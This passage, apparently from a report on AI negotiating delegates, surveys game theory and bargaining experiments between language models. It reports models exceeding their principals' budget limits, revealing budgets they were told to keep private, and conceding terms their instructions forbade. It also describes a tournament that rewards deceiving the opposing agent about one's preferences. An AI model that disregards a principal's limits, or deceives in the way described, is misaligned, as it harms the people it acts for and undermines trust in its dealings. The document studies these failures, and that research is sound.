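A principal can also make a delegate tougher by lying to it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies simple learning agents that play the same game many times and shift towards actions that would have earned more in earlier rounds. Each agent calculates earnings from figures that its user enters, such as production costs.

In the main example, two firms sell the same product. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms give their agents the true cost, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns a profit, scaled here to $100. If one firm enters a cost of 3/8 instead, its agent produces 1/4 and the rival's agent cuts back to 1/8. The firm that lied then earns $112.50, and the rival earns $56.25. But the rival can lie too, and in equilibrium both firms enter a cost of 2/5, both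 agents produce 1/5, and each firm earns only $72. Their customers benefit, because the price falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

The rival's agent sees only how much the other firm produces, not the false figure, but over many rounds that is enough to make it produce less. Repeated play can therefore replace the visible instructions that Ann needed.

Lying does not always hurt the users. Kolumbus and Nisan describe one game in which both users end up better off than if both had been honest, and a class of games in which each has a reason to lie but the lies cancel out. They also report a result about auctions from a companion paper. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves do best by bidding their true value. But users with learning agents gain by misreporting that value to their own agents. In a first-price auction, where people normally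 bid below their true value, users prefer to tell their agents the truth. A mechanism that is incentive compatible when people act for themselves may therefore not be when they use delegates.

This is a problem for Krier's idea of an advocate that learns its principal's detailed preferences, because the principal may not want it to know them. But these results come from simple algorithms over very long runs of play. When a language model bargains only once, the other side has much less to learn from, so a lie is more likely to cause an impasse than a concession.

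### Mediating the choice of delegates

In the 2026 position paper *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz of the Technion in Israel argue that a mediator should intervene when people choose their agents, before any bargaining starts. They call this stage the agent design game. Each player picks a model, a prompt and tools, and the payoff depends on what the others pick.

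In one of their invented examples, two parties negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but shifts power to the party that has it. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second party adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If both used strong models without the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23, but each would then gain by switching to a cheap model.

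If a platform banned the tool, both parties would still choose cheap models, but their payoffs would be 4.62 and 3.85, raising the total from 7.80 to 8.47. Madmon and Tennenholtz count this as an improvement, but the second party would get slightly less than before and could reasonably object.

The mediator can influence choices by promising money it never has to pay. Suppose two firms want their agents to use the same message format, but one prefers ordinary language and the other a structured format. The mediator promises each firm a large bonus if it chooses ordinary language and the other firm does not. Ordinary language is then the best choice whatever the other firm does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing.

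A mediator can also flip a coin and privately recommend a choice to each principal. In the first hard-and-soft game, it could recommend a hard delegate to the principal the coin picks and a soft one to the other. Neither gains by disobeying, and each expects $5 instead of $3.67. The arrangement fails when two hard delegates get $4 each, because the principal told to send a soft delegate does better by sending a hard one.

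Madmon and Tennenholtz also use results from actual bargaining between 13 older language models. Allowing only Google's Gemini models raised the two sides' combined payoff by about 11% in equilibrium. They had to exclude one outdated Gemini model, because including it created a second equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. Recommending pairs of models and offering small credits for compliance raised the combined payoff by about 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the credits. The platform is the obvious mediator, since it controls which models and tools people can use. But a platform that also sells models has its own reasons for restricting the list. Shahidi and colleagues see the same conflict of interest in agents that platforms lend to customers.

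### Delegates that read each other's code

Delegates might escape the contest without a mediator if they could read each other's code. Tennenholtz introduced this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004. Each principal submits a program that reads the other's program and then makes a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither principal can gain by submitting a different one.

In the version of the game where two hard delegates get $4 each, Ann and Ben can both submit a program that is soft if the other program is identical to it and hard otherwise. Both programs are then soft, and Ann and Ben get $5 each. If Ann submits any other program, Ben's is hard and she gets at most $4, so she no longer has a reason to choose a hard delegate.

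This particular program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two programs with the same strategy would clash if one were in C++ and the other in Python. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that cooperate without being identical and never cooperate with one that will exploit them. One such program is soft only if it finds a proof that the other will be soft towards it. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that two of these programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Roughly, the theorem says that if a system can prove that a claim would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the claim. Here, the claim is that both programs are soft, and if there were a proof of it, both would find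 it and be soft.

Each program must be able to see the code that will actually run. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if both players can change what their programs do without the other side noticing, the stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices) are the same as in the ordinary game. The contest returns if Ann can swap in a program that bargains hard but looks willing to concede.

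Programs can cooperate with only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight short programs that received clues about which of the eight they were facing. In one set-up, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that the other was of a kind they would cooperate with. When the clues removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other program's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

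Language models are much harder to read than these programs. Nobody knows how to prove from a model's billions of numerical weights that it will be soft. Its behaviour also depends on the prompt, the conversation and some randomness. Companies keep the weights of most leading models secret, and a principal would not want to reveal a prompt that contains their reservation value. ARIA's secure hardware could show which model and prompt are running, but not how the delegate will behave. Testing the delegate beforehand helps only if it cannot tell the test from the real negotiation.

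A language model could instead write a short program and let that program bargain. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models can understand such programs. They gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the $4 version of the hard-and-soft game. The best model was right 88% of the time, and current models are probably better. When models wrote the programs themselves, the models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. This approach could suit a delivery truck's clean air fee, which fits in a few lines of code, but not an open-ended conversation about what would make a street pleasant.

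### Agreements that do not require a prediction

Even delegates that can bind themselves perfectly have to agree on terms. In the version where two hard delegates get $2 each, Ann may expect Ben to yield while Ben expects Ann to yield. Each then expects $7 and won't sign an agreement to take $5. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looks for joint commitments that make both sides better off however the original contest would have gone, so neither side has to change its prediction to accept one.

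One of their schemes works for this game. Each delegate writes down "hard" or "soft", and a contract pays the principals the amounts in the table. If both write "hard", the principals share the $10 without fighting, but each keeps only $2, and the other $6 goes to an outsider who bought the right to it in advance. Writing "hard" is as risky as sending a hard delegate was, so both sides should choose as they would have in the original game. If the outsider expects both to write "hard" 4/9 of the time, the right is worth $2.67. Ann and Ben split that money, which raises what each expects from $3.67 to $5. If they kept the $6, both would write "hard" and get $5, and Ann would refuse to sign because she expects $7.

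The scheme needs a contract that binds both sides before they start, and an outsider who cannot influence what they write. The two sides must also agree on which improvement to use, and they may prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that agreeing tends to be harder when the sides can pay each other.

Above all, the delegates must treat the new game like the old one. That is doubtful for language models, which Mammadli and colleagues describe as sensitive to prompt wording. A model may be more likely to write "hard" when told that no fight will follow, even though the payoffs are the same. If both delegates always wrote "hard" while the outsider still paid $2.67, each principal would get $3.33, less than the $3.67 they expected from the original contest.

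## What programmed negotiators showed before language models

Researchers built software negotiators for decades before language models could bargain. Most of these programs exchange offers rather than arguments and follow a strategy that a programmer wrote in advance. This makes it easier to tell how much of an outcome comes from the negotiation's rules and how much from the agent's skill.

### Rules that make lying costly

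In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Rosenschein and Zlotkin asked what rules would make self-interested programs behave well. The research foundation IFAAMAS (2026) gave the book an award for influential work, noting that much earlier research had assumed agents share a goal. Rosenschein and Zlotkin instead pictured rival computer makers agreeing on how their customers' digital assistants would deal with each other. No maker can program another's assistant, but the makers can together choose rules that give every assistant a reason to be honest.

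In one of their examples, two letter carriers, here called Ann and Ben, can swap letters before they set out from the same post office. The addresses lie on an 8-mile ring road. Ann has one letter for a house 1 mile away in one direction and another for a house 3 miles away in the other. Ben has a letter for the far side of the ring. Alone, each would walk 8 miles, but one lap delivers everything, so if both are honest they toss a coin to decide who walks it, and each expects to walk 4 miles.

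Now suppose Ann hides the letter for the nearby house. She appears to have only 6 miles to walk, so nobody can expect her to agree to a full lap. Ben delivers both declared letters without walking any farther, and Ann walks 2 miles to deliver the hidden one.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin remove this temptation by changing what counts as a deal. One carrier must deliver all the declared letters, and a weighted coin decides which one. Nash's formula sets the weights from the distance each would have walked alone. Ann's false claim gives her a 3/8 chance of walking the full lap, and otherwise she still has to walk 2 miles to deliver the hidden letter. On average she walks 4.25 miles, slightly more than if she had been honest.

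They proved that hiding tasks never helps a negotiator under this rule, provided that doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately. Inventing tasks sometimes still helps. If Ann invents a letter, Ben can expose the lie by asking her to hand it over, unless she can quickly write an advertisement and address it. In a narrower class of problems, such as sharing the work of database searches, neither kind of lie helps.

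These results depend on both sides being able to work out how burdensome any list of tasks is. Ann and Ben can do this because they have the same map and only the letters are secret. In the dispute between the bar and its neighbours, the burden itself is secret. Rosenschein and Zlotkin found lying harder to prevent in problems more general than Ann and Ben's.

### Offers against a deadline

Most programmed negotiators use the alternating-offers protocol. One side makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. The protocol doesn't specify how fast to concede. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) proposed several families of tactics for this, drawing on a project in which agents bargained on behalf of departments of British Telecom and its suppliers.

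The best-known family depends only on time. For a buyer, the offer at time t is

opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × (t/T)^(1/β)

where T is the deadline, the limit is the buyer's reservation value, and β controls the pace. An agent with β below 1 holds firm until late. Negotiators call this a Boulware tactic, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive famous for making one offer and sticking to it. An agent with β above 1 is a conceder and gives most of its ground early.

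Suppose Ann wants to buy Ben's bicycle. Her agent opens at $100 and may pay up to $200.

| Time used | Patient agent (β = 0.2) | Impatient agent (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $100 |
| 20% | $100 | $172 |
| 50% | $103 | $187 |
| 80% | $133 | $196 |
| 90% | $159 | $198 |
| 100% | $200 | $200 |

Ben's agent opens at $220 and will not go below $120, so the surplus is $80. If Ann's agent is patient and Ben's is impatient, their offers meet at roughly $125, about three-quarters of the way through the available time, and Ann gets $75 of the surplus. Two impatient agents settle on $160 in the first tenth of the time, while two patient agents reach the same price with only a tenth of the time left.

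Waiting that long is risky when the deadlines differ. If Ben has half as much time as Ann, her patient agent is still offering $103 when his agent reaches its minimum of $120, and the talks end without a deal.

Faratin and colleagues tested nine groups of tactics against each other in simulated price negotiations. Some tactics were based on time and others on imitating the opponent. They expected the toughest agents to do best when deadlines were long. The tough agents earned a lot from the deals they made but made significantly fewer of them, and agents that conceded at a roughly steady pace did better overall.

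In the same experiments, two small details of the setup initially led buyers to earn more than sellers with identical tactics. First, some agents copied their opponent's last concession as a percentage, and a given percentage of a seller's high price is more money than the same percentage of a buyer's low offer. Second, the buyer always moved first, which mattered for agents that conceded quickly. The gap closed once the researchers removed the agents that copied concessions and picked the first mover at random.

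### A yearly tournament

Since 2010, researchers have entered their programs in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) analyses the 2011 competition, which drew 18 teams. Every agent negotiated with every other in scenarios that the teams had designed, and each pair had three minutes to agree on several issues at once, such as a laptop's brand, disk and monitor. Each agent had the value of every possible deal to its own side, on a scale from 0 to 1, but no information about the other side's preferences. It had no memory of earlier opponents and earned nothing if the pair failed to agree.

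The winner was HardHeaded, from Delft University of Technology. It conceded slowly at first and faster later, and it inferred what its opponent valued from the features the opponent kept asking for. Among deals equally good for its own side, it then proposed the one the opponent would probably like best. This can benefit both principals, because when a negotiation covers several issues, the agents have to discover which deals leave both sides better off. Another finalist, Gahboninho, began with small concessions to test the opponent and became more competitive the more the opponent conceded.

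Tough bargaining worked mainly against agents that conceded. Baarslag and colleagues found that the best strategies exploited opponents that conceded steadily. Against an opponent that refused to concede, some agents accepted a poor deal, while others held out and risked getting nothing. Some strategies did well in the tournament only because they could exploit weaker agents, and did not necessarily do well against the top agents or copies of themselves.

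This is a problem for anyone who chooses a delegate from a ranking. If everyone picks the top agent, it will mostly bargain with copies of itself, which the ranking hardly measures. Rankings can also change with the opponents and the tasks. *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports that DoNA, which came second in 2014, lost to every other agent in a further experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios.

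Winning has rarely required much sophistication. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) notes that most entries, including winners, follow hand-written rules, though it also calls the tasks relatively simple. The results from 2025 are mixed, but Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, describe one league where simple rules won again. Its agents ran factories that bargained with many suppliers and customers at once, and for the second year in a row the winners relied on rules of thumb about the business instead of elaborate models of their opponents. One joint winner, AlmostEqualAgent, aimed to share the surplus fairly and settle quickly, and it scored within about 0.2% of the best agent.

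Another league rewarded planning, because each agent negotiated with several opponents in turn and the value of each deal depended on the later ones. An agent might, for example, want to buy ten units in total from different sellers. The number of combinations grew so fast that many entries had memory problems. One of the two joint winners searched a limited tree of possible futures, and the other used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to decide how fast to concede.

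In 2026, the organisers started to reward deception. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), which sets out the rules, gives the example of two people dividing a basket of fruit. One likes cherries best and bananas least, and knows the other loves bananas. By pretending to love bananas too, the first can "give them up" in return for all the apples and cherries. The other person thinks this is a fair compromise but gets a worse deal than honest bargaining would have brought.

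An agent's score has two parts. The first runs from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for the best deal possible. The second is a share of one extra point, which the two agents divide according to how accurately each guessed the other's preferences. An agent can therefore gain almost as much by making its preferences hard to guess as by getting the best deal possible. A principal might want a delegate with this skill, but would not want the other side's delegate to have it.

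Recent editions have also included human negotiators. In a 2025 pilot, conference participants held 1,456 negotiations against agents. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes the first full league of this kind, which let agents send free text with their offers and gave prizes both for what they gained and for how people rated them. For 2027, ANAC (2026) has announced a league in which a person and an agent bargain as one team.

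### Random traders and fast ones

The effects of rules and skill are easier to separate in markets with many traders than in bargaining between two parties. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in a laboratory market with programs that named prices at random. The market was a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. The programs had no memory and did not try to earn a profit. In one version, their only restriction was that no buyer could pay more than the item was worth to it and no seller could accept less than the item's cost.

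With that restriction, the random traders captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. Without it, they captured much less. Suppose the lowest asking price is $50. A buyer who values the item at $100 and bids at random between $0 and $100 will reach that price half the time, while a buyer who values it at $40 never will. Together, the limits and the auction move items to the people who value them most, even though no trader is trying to do this.

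The limit in this experiment is a reservation value, which a conventional program can enforce with one line of code. A language model told not to go below $20 keeps to that limit only as reliably as it follows instructions, unless separate software checks its offers. The result also depends on competition, and the last neighbour holding out against the bar faces none. Gode and Sunder's headline figure measures only the total gain, not how the traders divide it.

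In *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM (2001) put six people and six software agents in the same market. Some agents adjusted their profit margins in response to other traders' prices, and others used recent bids and trades to estimate which prices the other side would accept. Earlier markets with only people or only agents had come close to perfect efficiency, so the researchers did not expect either group to have much of an edge. But the agents consistently earned more, about 20% on average. Speed was probably part of the reason, since a program can accept a good offer before a person has finished reading it.

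In the double auction, good rules secured most of the total gain even when traders had no skill, while skill and speed shifted money from people to agents. A capability gap in a busy market therefore mostly affects who gets the money. When two parties bargain over several issues, skill also affects whether they find a good deal at all. HardHeaded, for example, searched for offers that its opponent would like.

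### Preferences as a complete list of numbers

All of these agents had an advantage that a real delegate lacks, because the programmer or organiser told them exactly what their principal wanted. Agents in *Rules of Encounter* were given distances, and those in the double auctions were given values and costs. Agents in ANAC are given utility functions, which assign a score to every possible deal. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes these functions as private and fixed during the negotiation.

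In the largest scenario in the 2011 final, an electricity company and a large customer negotiate over how much power the customer will save in each of eight periods of the day, with five possible levels for each period. That makes 390,625 possible agreements, and each agent knows its exact score for all of them. The organisers kept this manageable by making the scores additive, so an agent can calculate its score for any agreement from eight weights and forty smaller scores.

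Few households could write down those forty-eight numbers for their own electricity use. Even if they could, additive scores cannot express a wish such as "cut the heating in the morning or in the evening, but not both". A delegate that bargained perfectly from those scores could agree to both cuts and leave the household cold all day. People can state such a wish to a language model in ordinary words, but later trials have tested how much a model can learn from a short interview about what a person wants.

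The preferences are also fixed. An ANAC agent can learn what the other side wants and use it to find a better deal, but what it learns doesn't change what its own side wants. In contrast, the bar owner might be swayed by learning about the newborn upstairs.

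## Bargaining experiments between language models

To negotiate, a language model needs only a prompt that describes the deal, the principal's interests and the limits it must respect, so no programmer has to write its strategy. To test how well models negotiate, researchers have two of them bargain with each other, sometimes thousands of times, and compare the results with the best deals available.

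### How a test works

Suppose Ann and Ben leave the sale of the bicycle to language models. As before, Ann's model must not pay more than $200, and Ben's must not accept less than $120. Neither model sees the other's prompt. Ben's model opens at $220 and mentions the new tyres. Ann's model points out a scratch and offers $140. Ben's model comes down to $190, Ann's goes up to $170, and Ben's accepts.

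The researchers' software then extracts the price and calculates the scores. Of the $80 surplus, Ann gets $30 (37.5%) and Ben gets $50 (62.5%). The deal captures the whole surplus, so its efficiency is 100%. A price of $140 would have been just as efficient but would have shifted $30 from Ben to Ann. If the talks had failed, the whole $80 would have been lost. At a price of $210, Ann's model would have broken its limit and left her $10 worse off than with no deal. Their results would still add up to $80, so researchers count broken limits separately.

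Bargaining tests are harder when the models must settle more than a price. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, have two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair and gives each agent 150 points, but both get 200 if each takes all of the good it prefers.

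These tests leave out much of ordinary bargaining. No real person owns the bicycle, wants to ride it, or could regret the deal. Each negotiation is independent of the others, so a model that bluffs or breaks off talks doesn't damage anyone's reputation. Like the programmed negotiators, the models are given their principals' preferences as numbers or a ranked list. This makes the results easier to interpret, because a bad deal cannot be blamed on a principal's vague instructions. Tests in which human participants write the instructions restore some of what is missing.

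### Value that both sides lose

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit, and a shop sells it for $60. The shop knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40, while the manufacturer thinks both are equally likely. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

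If demand is high, the best order is 80 units, which yields a surplus of about $2,160 after allowing for some unsold stock. A payment of $3,500 would give the manufacturer a profit of $1,100 and the shop about $1,060. If they settled on 60 units, the surplus would be only about $1,795, and no payment could make up the missing $365. Models making the manufacturer's opening offer proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the two levels of demand. Haggling corrected most of this error, and shops with high demand ended up ordering only about 7% less than the best quantity.

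Liang and Xu compared the models with a Bayesian benchmark, which is how two perfectly rational parties would bargain if each drew the right conclusions from the other's offers. Both sides know that a worthwhile deal always exists, so the limit Myerson and Satterthwaite proved does not apply, and rational parties capture nearly all the surplus. In the main tests, each model bargained 240 times with a copy of itself.

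| | Agreement | Average rounds | Surplus captured | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older baseline models, such as GPT-4o-mini | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Mid-tier models, such as GPT-5-mini | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Flagship models, such as GPT-5.2 | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Rational benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | none |

Overall, the models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the surplus. Poor contract terms accounted for 63% of the shortfall, failed talks for 24% and loss-making deals for 12%.

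Liang and Xu conclude that capability determines how much value delegates create. The averages support this, but the capability tiers are crude. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the baseline models, captured 98.7% of the surplus, about as much as the flagships, while GPT-4o-mini captured 84.6%. The experimental conditions explained only 7% of the variation in efficiency between profitable deals, and capability accounted for 66% of that explained share, so a better model raises the average but the result of any single negotiation remains hard to predict.

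The models also took 2.98 rounds on average, while rational parties would have taken 1.25. In the main tests, each extra round shrank a side's profit by between 10% and 60%, depending on how impatient the prompt said it was. After these losses, the models kept only 66% of the surplus, and the flagships did no better than the baseline models because they haggled for longer.

The penalty for delay is mostly artificial, because a round between two delegates takes seconds. When Liang and Xu removed it from the prompts and the scoring, the talks lasted longer but were just as efficient. Delay would matter if a person had to approve every offer, or if the goods lost value while the delegates bargained.

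### Value that moves from one side to the other

When a strong model bargains with a weaker one, the total surplus can stay the same while one side earns much less. Liang and Xu had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargain with the smaller GPT-5-mini, and the mixed pairs captured as much of the surplus as two copies of the same model did. The manufacturer's average profit was $931 when GPT-5.2 acted for it and $680 when the models swapped roles. GPT-5.2 got better terms as a seller partly by holding out longer.

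Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and other researchers had models haggle over consumer goods. Buyers with a weaker model paid about 2% more than they would have with evenly matched models, while sellers with a weaker model lost up to 14%. Stanford HAI calls the 14% a loss of profit, but the researchers measured what buyers paid, so sellers' profits fell by much more.

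Suppose a shop buys a phone for $800 and would normally sell it for $940. If its delegate accepts 14% less, the price is $808 and the shop's profit falls from $140 to $8. A buyer who pays 2% more loses about $19. The 14% figure comes from GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time. Two small Qwen models lost about 7% or 8% of the price as sellers.

The more capable model doesn't always get the larger share when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu ran 1,440 negotiations between flagship models from three companies, and all ended in agreement. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller, although its deals with copies of itself had been about as efficient as those of the other flagships. Gemini opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max tended to ask for its costs plus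 a margin and then make concessions.

Here both sides also lost something from the soft bargaining. Pairs captured between 92% and 94% of the surplus when Qwen3-Max was selling, but more than 98% when it was buying. Liang and Xu cannot tell whether such differences come from each company's data, training or safety rules. The pattern persisted when the models could exchange only numbers, so it does not depend on one model persuading another with words.

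A top-ranked delegate may still be a poor seller, which weakens the idea that a voucher for a top model would protect somebody with little money. The model's record against copies of itself may not reveal this problem. When two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained with each other, the buyer got 91% of the surplus. That result alone could mean the model was a tough buyer or a soft seller, and only the matches against other companies' models showed how badly it sold.

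Patience mattered more than the choice of model. The prompts gave both models the rate at which each side's profit would shrink, and the more patient side got more. But the models split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. When the buyer was very impatient and the seller was patient, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% under rational bargaining. In the reverse case, the buyer got 71% instead of 91%. So a party with a weak position may do better when language models bargain than when perfectly rational bargainers do.

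The principal can also choose what to tell the delegate about patience. When waiting really cost the principal 10% a round, five of the nine buyer models earned more on average if the prompt overstated that cost, making them less patient. Seven of the nine seller models earned more if the prompt understated a real cost of 30%, making them more patient. This resembles Kolumbus and Nisan's result about misleading one's own delegate, except that each model also saw the other side's figure presented as fact. A real counterpart would have no reason to believe a claim of unlimited patience. Liang and Xu also varied only one side's figure at a time, so they did not test what happens when both principals exaggerate.

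### Knowing what the other side wants

A delegate informed of the other side's priorities can concede terms that matter little to its own side in return for terms that matter more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each side from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal deal.

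| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller the list raised the buyer's score. The seller's own score fell by so little that the drop could be chance, but when Cosentino and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained almost the same amount and the seller again gained nothing. The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed talks count as 0, the informed seller's average drops from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's gain disappears.

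The models had understood the lists. Cosentino and colleagues examined the reasoning that each model wrote before its messages and found that, by the middle of the talks, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities with more than 70% accuracy. One buyer noted before any offer that the seller wanted a high price, preferred to sell a sedan and cared little about the trade-in allowance.

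But the models seldom used this knowledge to get something in return. Sellers in particular moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted without asking for anything back. When the two sides preferred different options for features such as the vehicle type or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the vehicle type or the interior did not recover the loss through the price, which was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way. The final price followed the first price either side named and had little to do with how much either side cared about money.

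The prompts may have encouraged some of this, since both models were told that making a deal was important. But informed models were also told never to give away for free something the other side valued, and the sellers did so anyway.

In a further test, Cosentino and colleagues made both models write a plan before each offer, naming one thing to give and one thing to ask for. Each plan made sense individually, but the two sides' plans worked against each other. In one negotiation, the buyer proposed a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller responded by offering free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Among informed pairs, the plans raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient.

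The lists helped the two sides find better deals. When both models had one, the average distance between their deal and the nearest efficient one fell by more than a third. Delegates that tell each other their principals' priorities could therefore reduce the value both sides lose. These models were too accommodating to exploit what they learned, but a tougher model might do so.

A reservation value is riskier to reveal than a ranking, because exploiting a single number takes little planning. In the consumer-goods study, the buyer models had instructions not to disclose their budgets unless they had to, but many revealed them when the seller asked. Some sellers then quoted a price close to the budget, even when that was above the ordinary retail price, and the buyers accepted it. Buyers with generous budgets bargained less and often took the first price within their limit.

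### Rules that reward honesty

Mechanism design offers guarantees about what happens when every party follows its best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether two small models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, behave as those guarantees assume. They wanted to improve on two standards for agents: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which carries messages between agents. Neither standard includes anything to make a negotiation efficient or fair, so they added a fixed format for offers and a program that checks each message before delivering it. For example, the program rejects an offer that is made out of turn or allocates more than 100% of a good.

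Each model took part in 30 negotiations over the division of goods A and B in each condition. In free conversation, Llama 3.1 reached agreement about 97% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 93% of the time. The fixed format raised both to 100%. Deals in free conversation captured about 75% of the possible points, the same as an even split of both goods. With the format and the checks, Llama 3.1 captured 78% and Llama 4 Scout 83%. The checks made Llama 3.1's results much less erratic, but they cannot steer it from an even split to the better trade, because an even split breaks no rule.

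Albayaydh and Zhao then ran a second-price auction, which rewards honest bids, with three bidders who valued an item at, for example, 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the item went to the bidder who valued it most in all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1's winning bid ranged from 75 to 100 and was exactly 90 only once.

Albayaydh and Zhao take this to show that a guarantee of honesty may hold for one model and fail for another. More precisely, the auction still rewarded honesty, and Llama 3.1 failed to follow its best strategy. With the next bidder at 65, the mistake cost nothing, so checking only whether the right bidder won would have shown no difference between the two models. If another bidder had valued the item at 80, a bid of 75 would have missed a profitable purchase, and if another had bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won the item at a loss.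 Even under an incentive-compatible mechanism, a delegate has to work out that honesty is its best strategy or follow an instruction to be honest.

In a third task, three agents had to agree on who would do which of five jobs, and they succeeded in one of 24 attempts. This is weak evidence about bargaining in groups, because the agents had just six rounds to reach an identical answer and Albayaydh and Zhao found faults in their own set-up.

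### Which weaknesses newer models have lost

Newer models break their principals' limits much less often. In the consumer-goods study, GPT-3.5 went over budget in 6% of negotiations and the small Qwen2.5-7B in 12%. Six newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did so in 0.4% to 3%. As sellers, the two weak models went below the wholesale price in 6% and 8% of negotiations, and the six newer ones in less than 2%. Some budgets were deliberately set below the seller's cost, so that the right decision was to walk away.

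In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and the delegate agreed to pay $900. If the phone was worth only $500 to the buyer and had cost the seller $800, the buyer lost $400 and the seller gained $100. Together they were $300 worse off, because the phone was worth less to the buyer than it had cost the seller.

Weaker models were also the main ones to pay more than the retail price or haggle endlessly. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models never paid above the retail price. Endless haggling was most common when Qwen2.5-7B had a low budget and kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price. Liang and Xu's flagship models all reached agreement within ten rounds, though they had only two terms to settle and some deal was always possible. With ten terms and hard limits on several of them, Qwen3-235B still failed to reach a deal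 in at least 10% of negotiations under most conditions.

Whether a model keeps to its limit also depends on how hard the limit is to check. GPT-4o-mini was the best of the nine models at staying within a stated budget, exceeding it in only 0.4% of negotiations. But in Liang and Xu's supply-chain test, 36% of its deals with copies of itself lost money for one side, although its instructions were to reject such deals. Checking a budget only requires comparing two numbers, while the model playing the shop has to work out its expected profit when demand is uncertain. Most of the loss-making deals came from shops that overestimated their revenue.

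The models that reason step by step before answering made far fewer of these mistakes. But one side still lost money in three of the 1,440 deals between flagship models, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Separate software that calculates the profit before a delegate can sign would catch such cases.

Giving away concessions and following the first price are more persistent faults, since they appeared in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models from 2025. The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, and later ones may bargain better. Better bargaining would reduce the value that both sides lose, but it would not by itself close the gap between stronger and weaker models. GPT-5-mini rarely accepted a loss-making deal and negotiated far better than GPT-4o-mini, yet it still got the worse terms against GPT-5.2.

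## Experiments in which people instruct delegates

When researchers have two language models bargain, they usually write both prompts themselves. A real delegate takes instructions from the person it represents, and two people with the same model may instruct it very differently. Participants wrote a delegate's instructions in some experiments and decided at each move whether to let an AI act for them in others.

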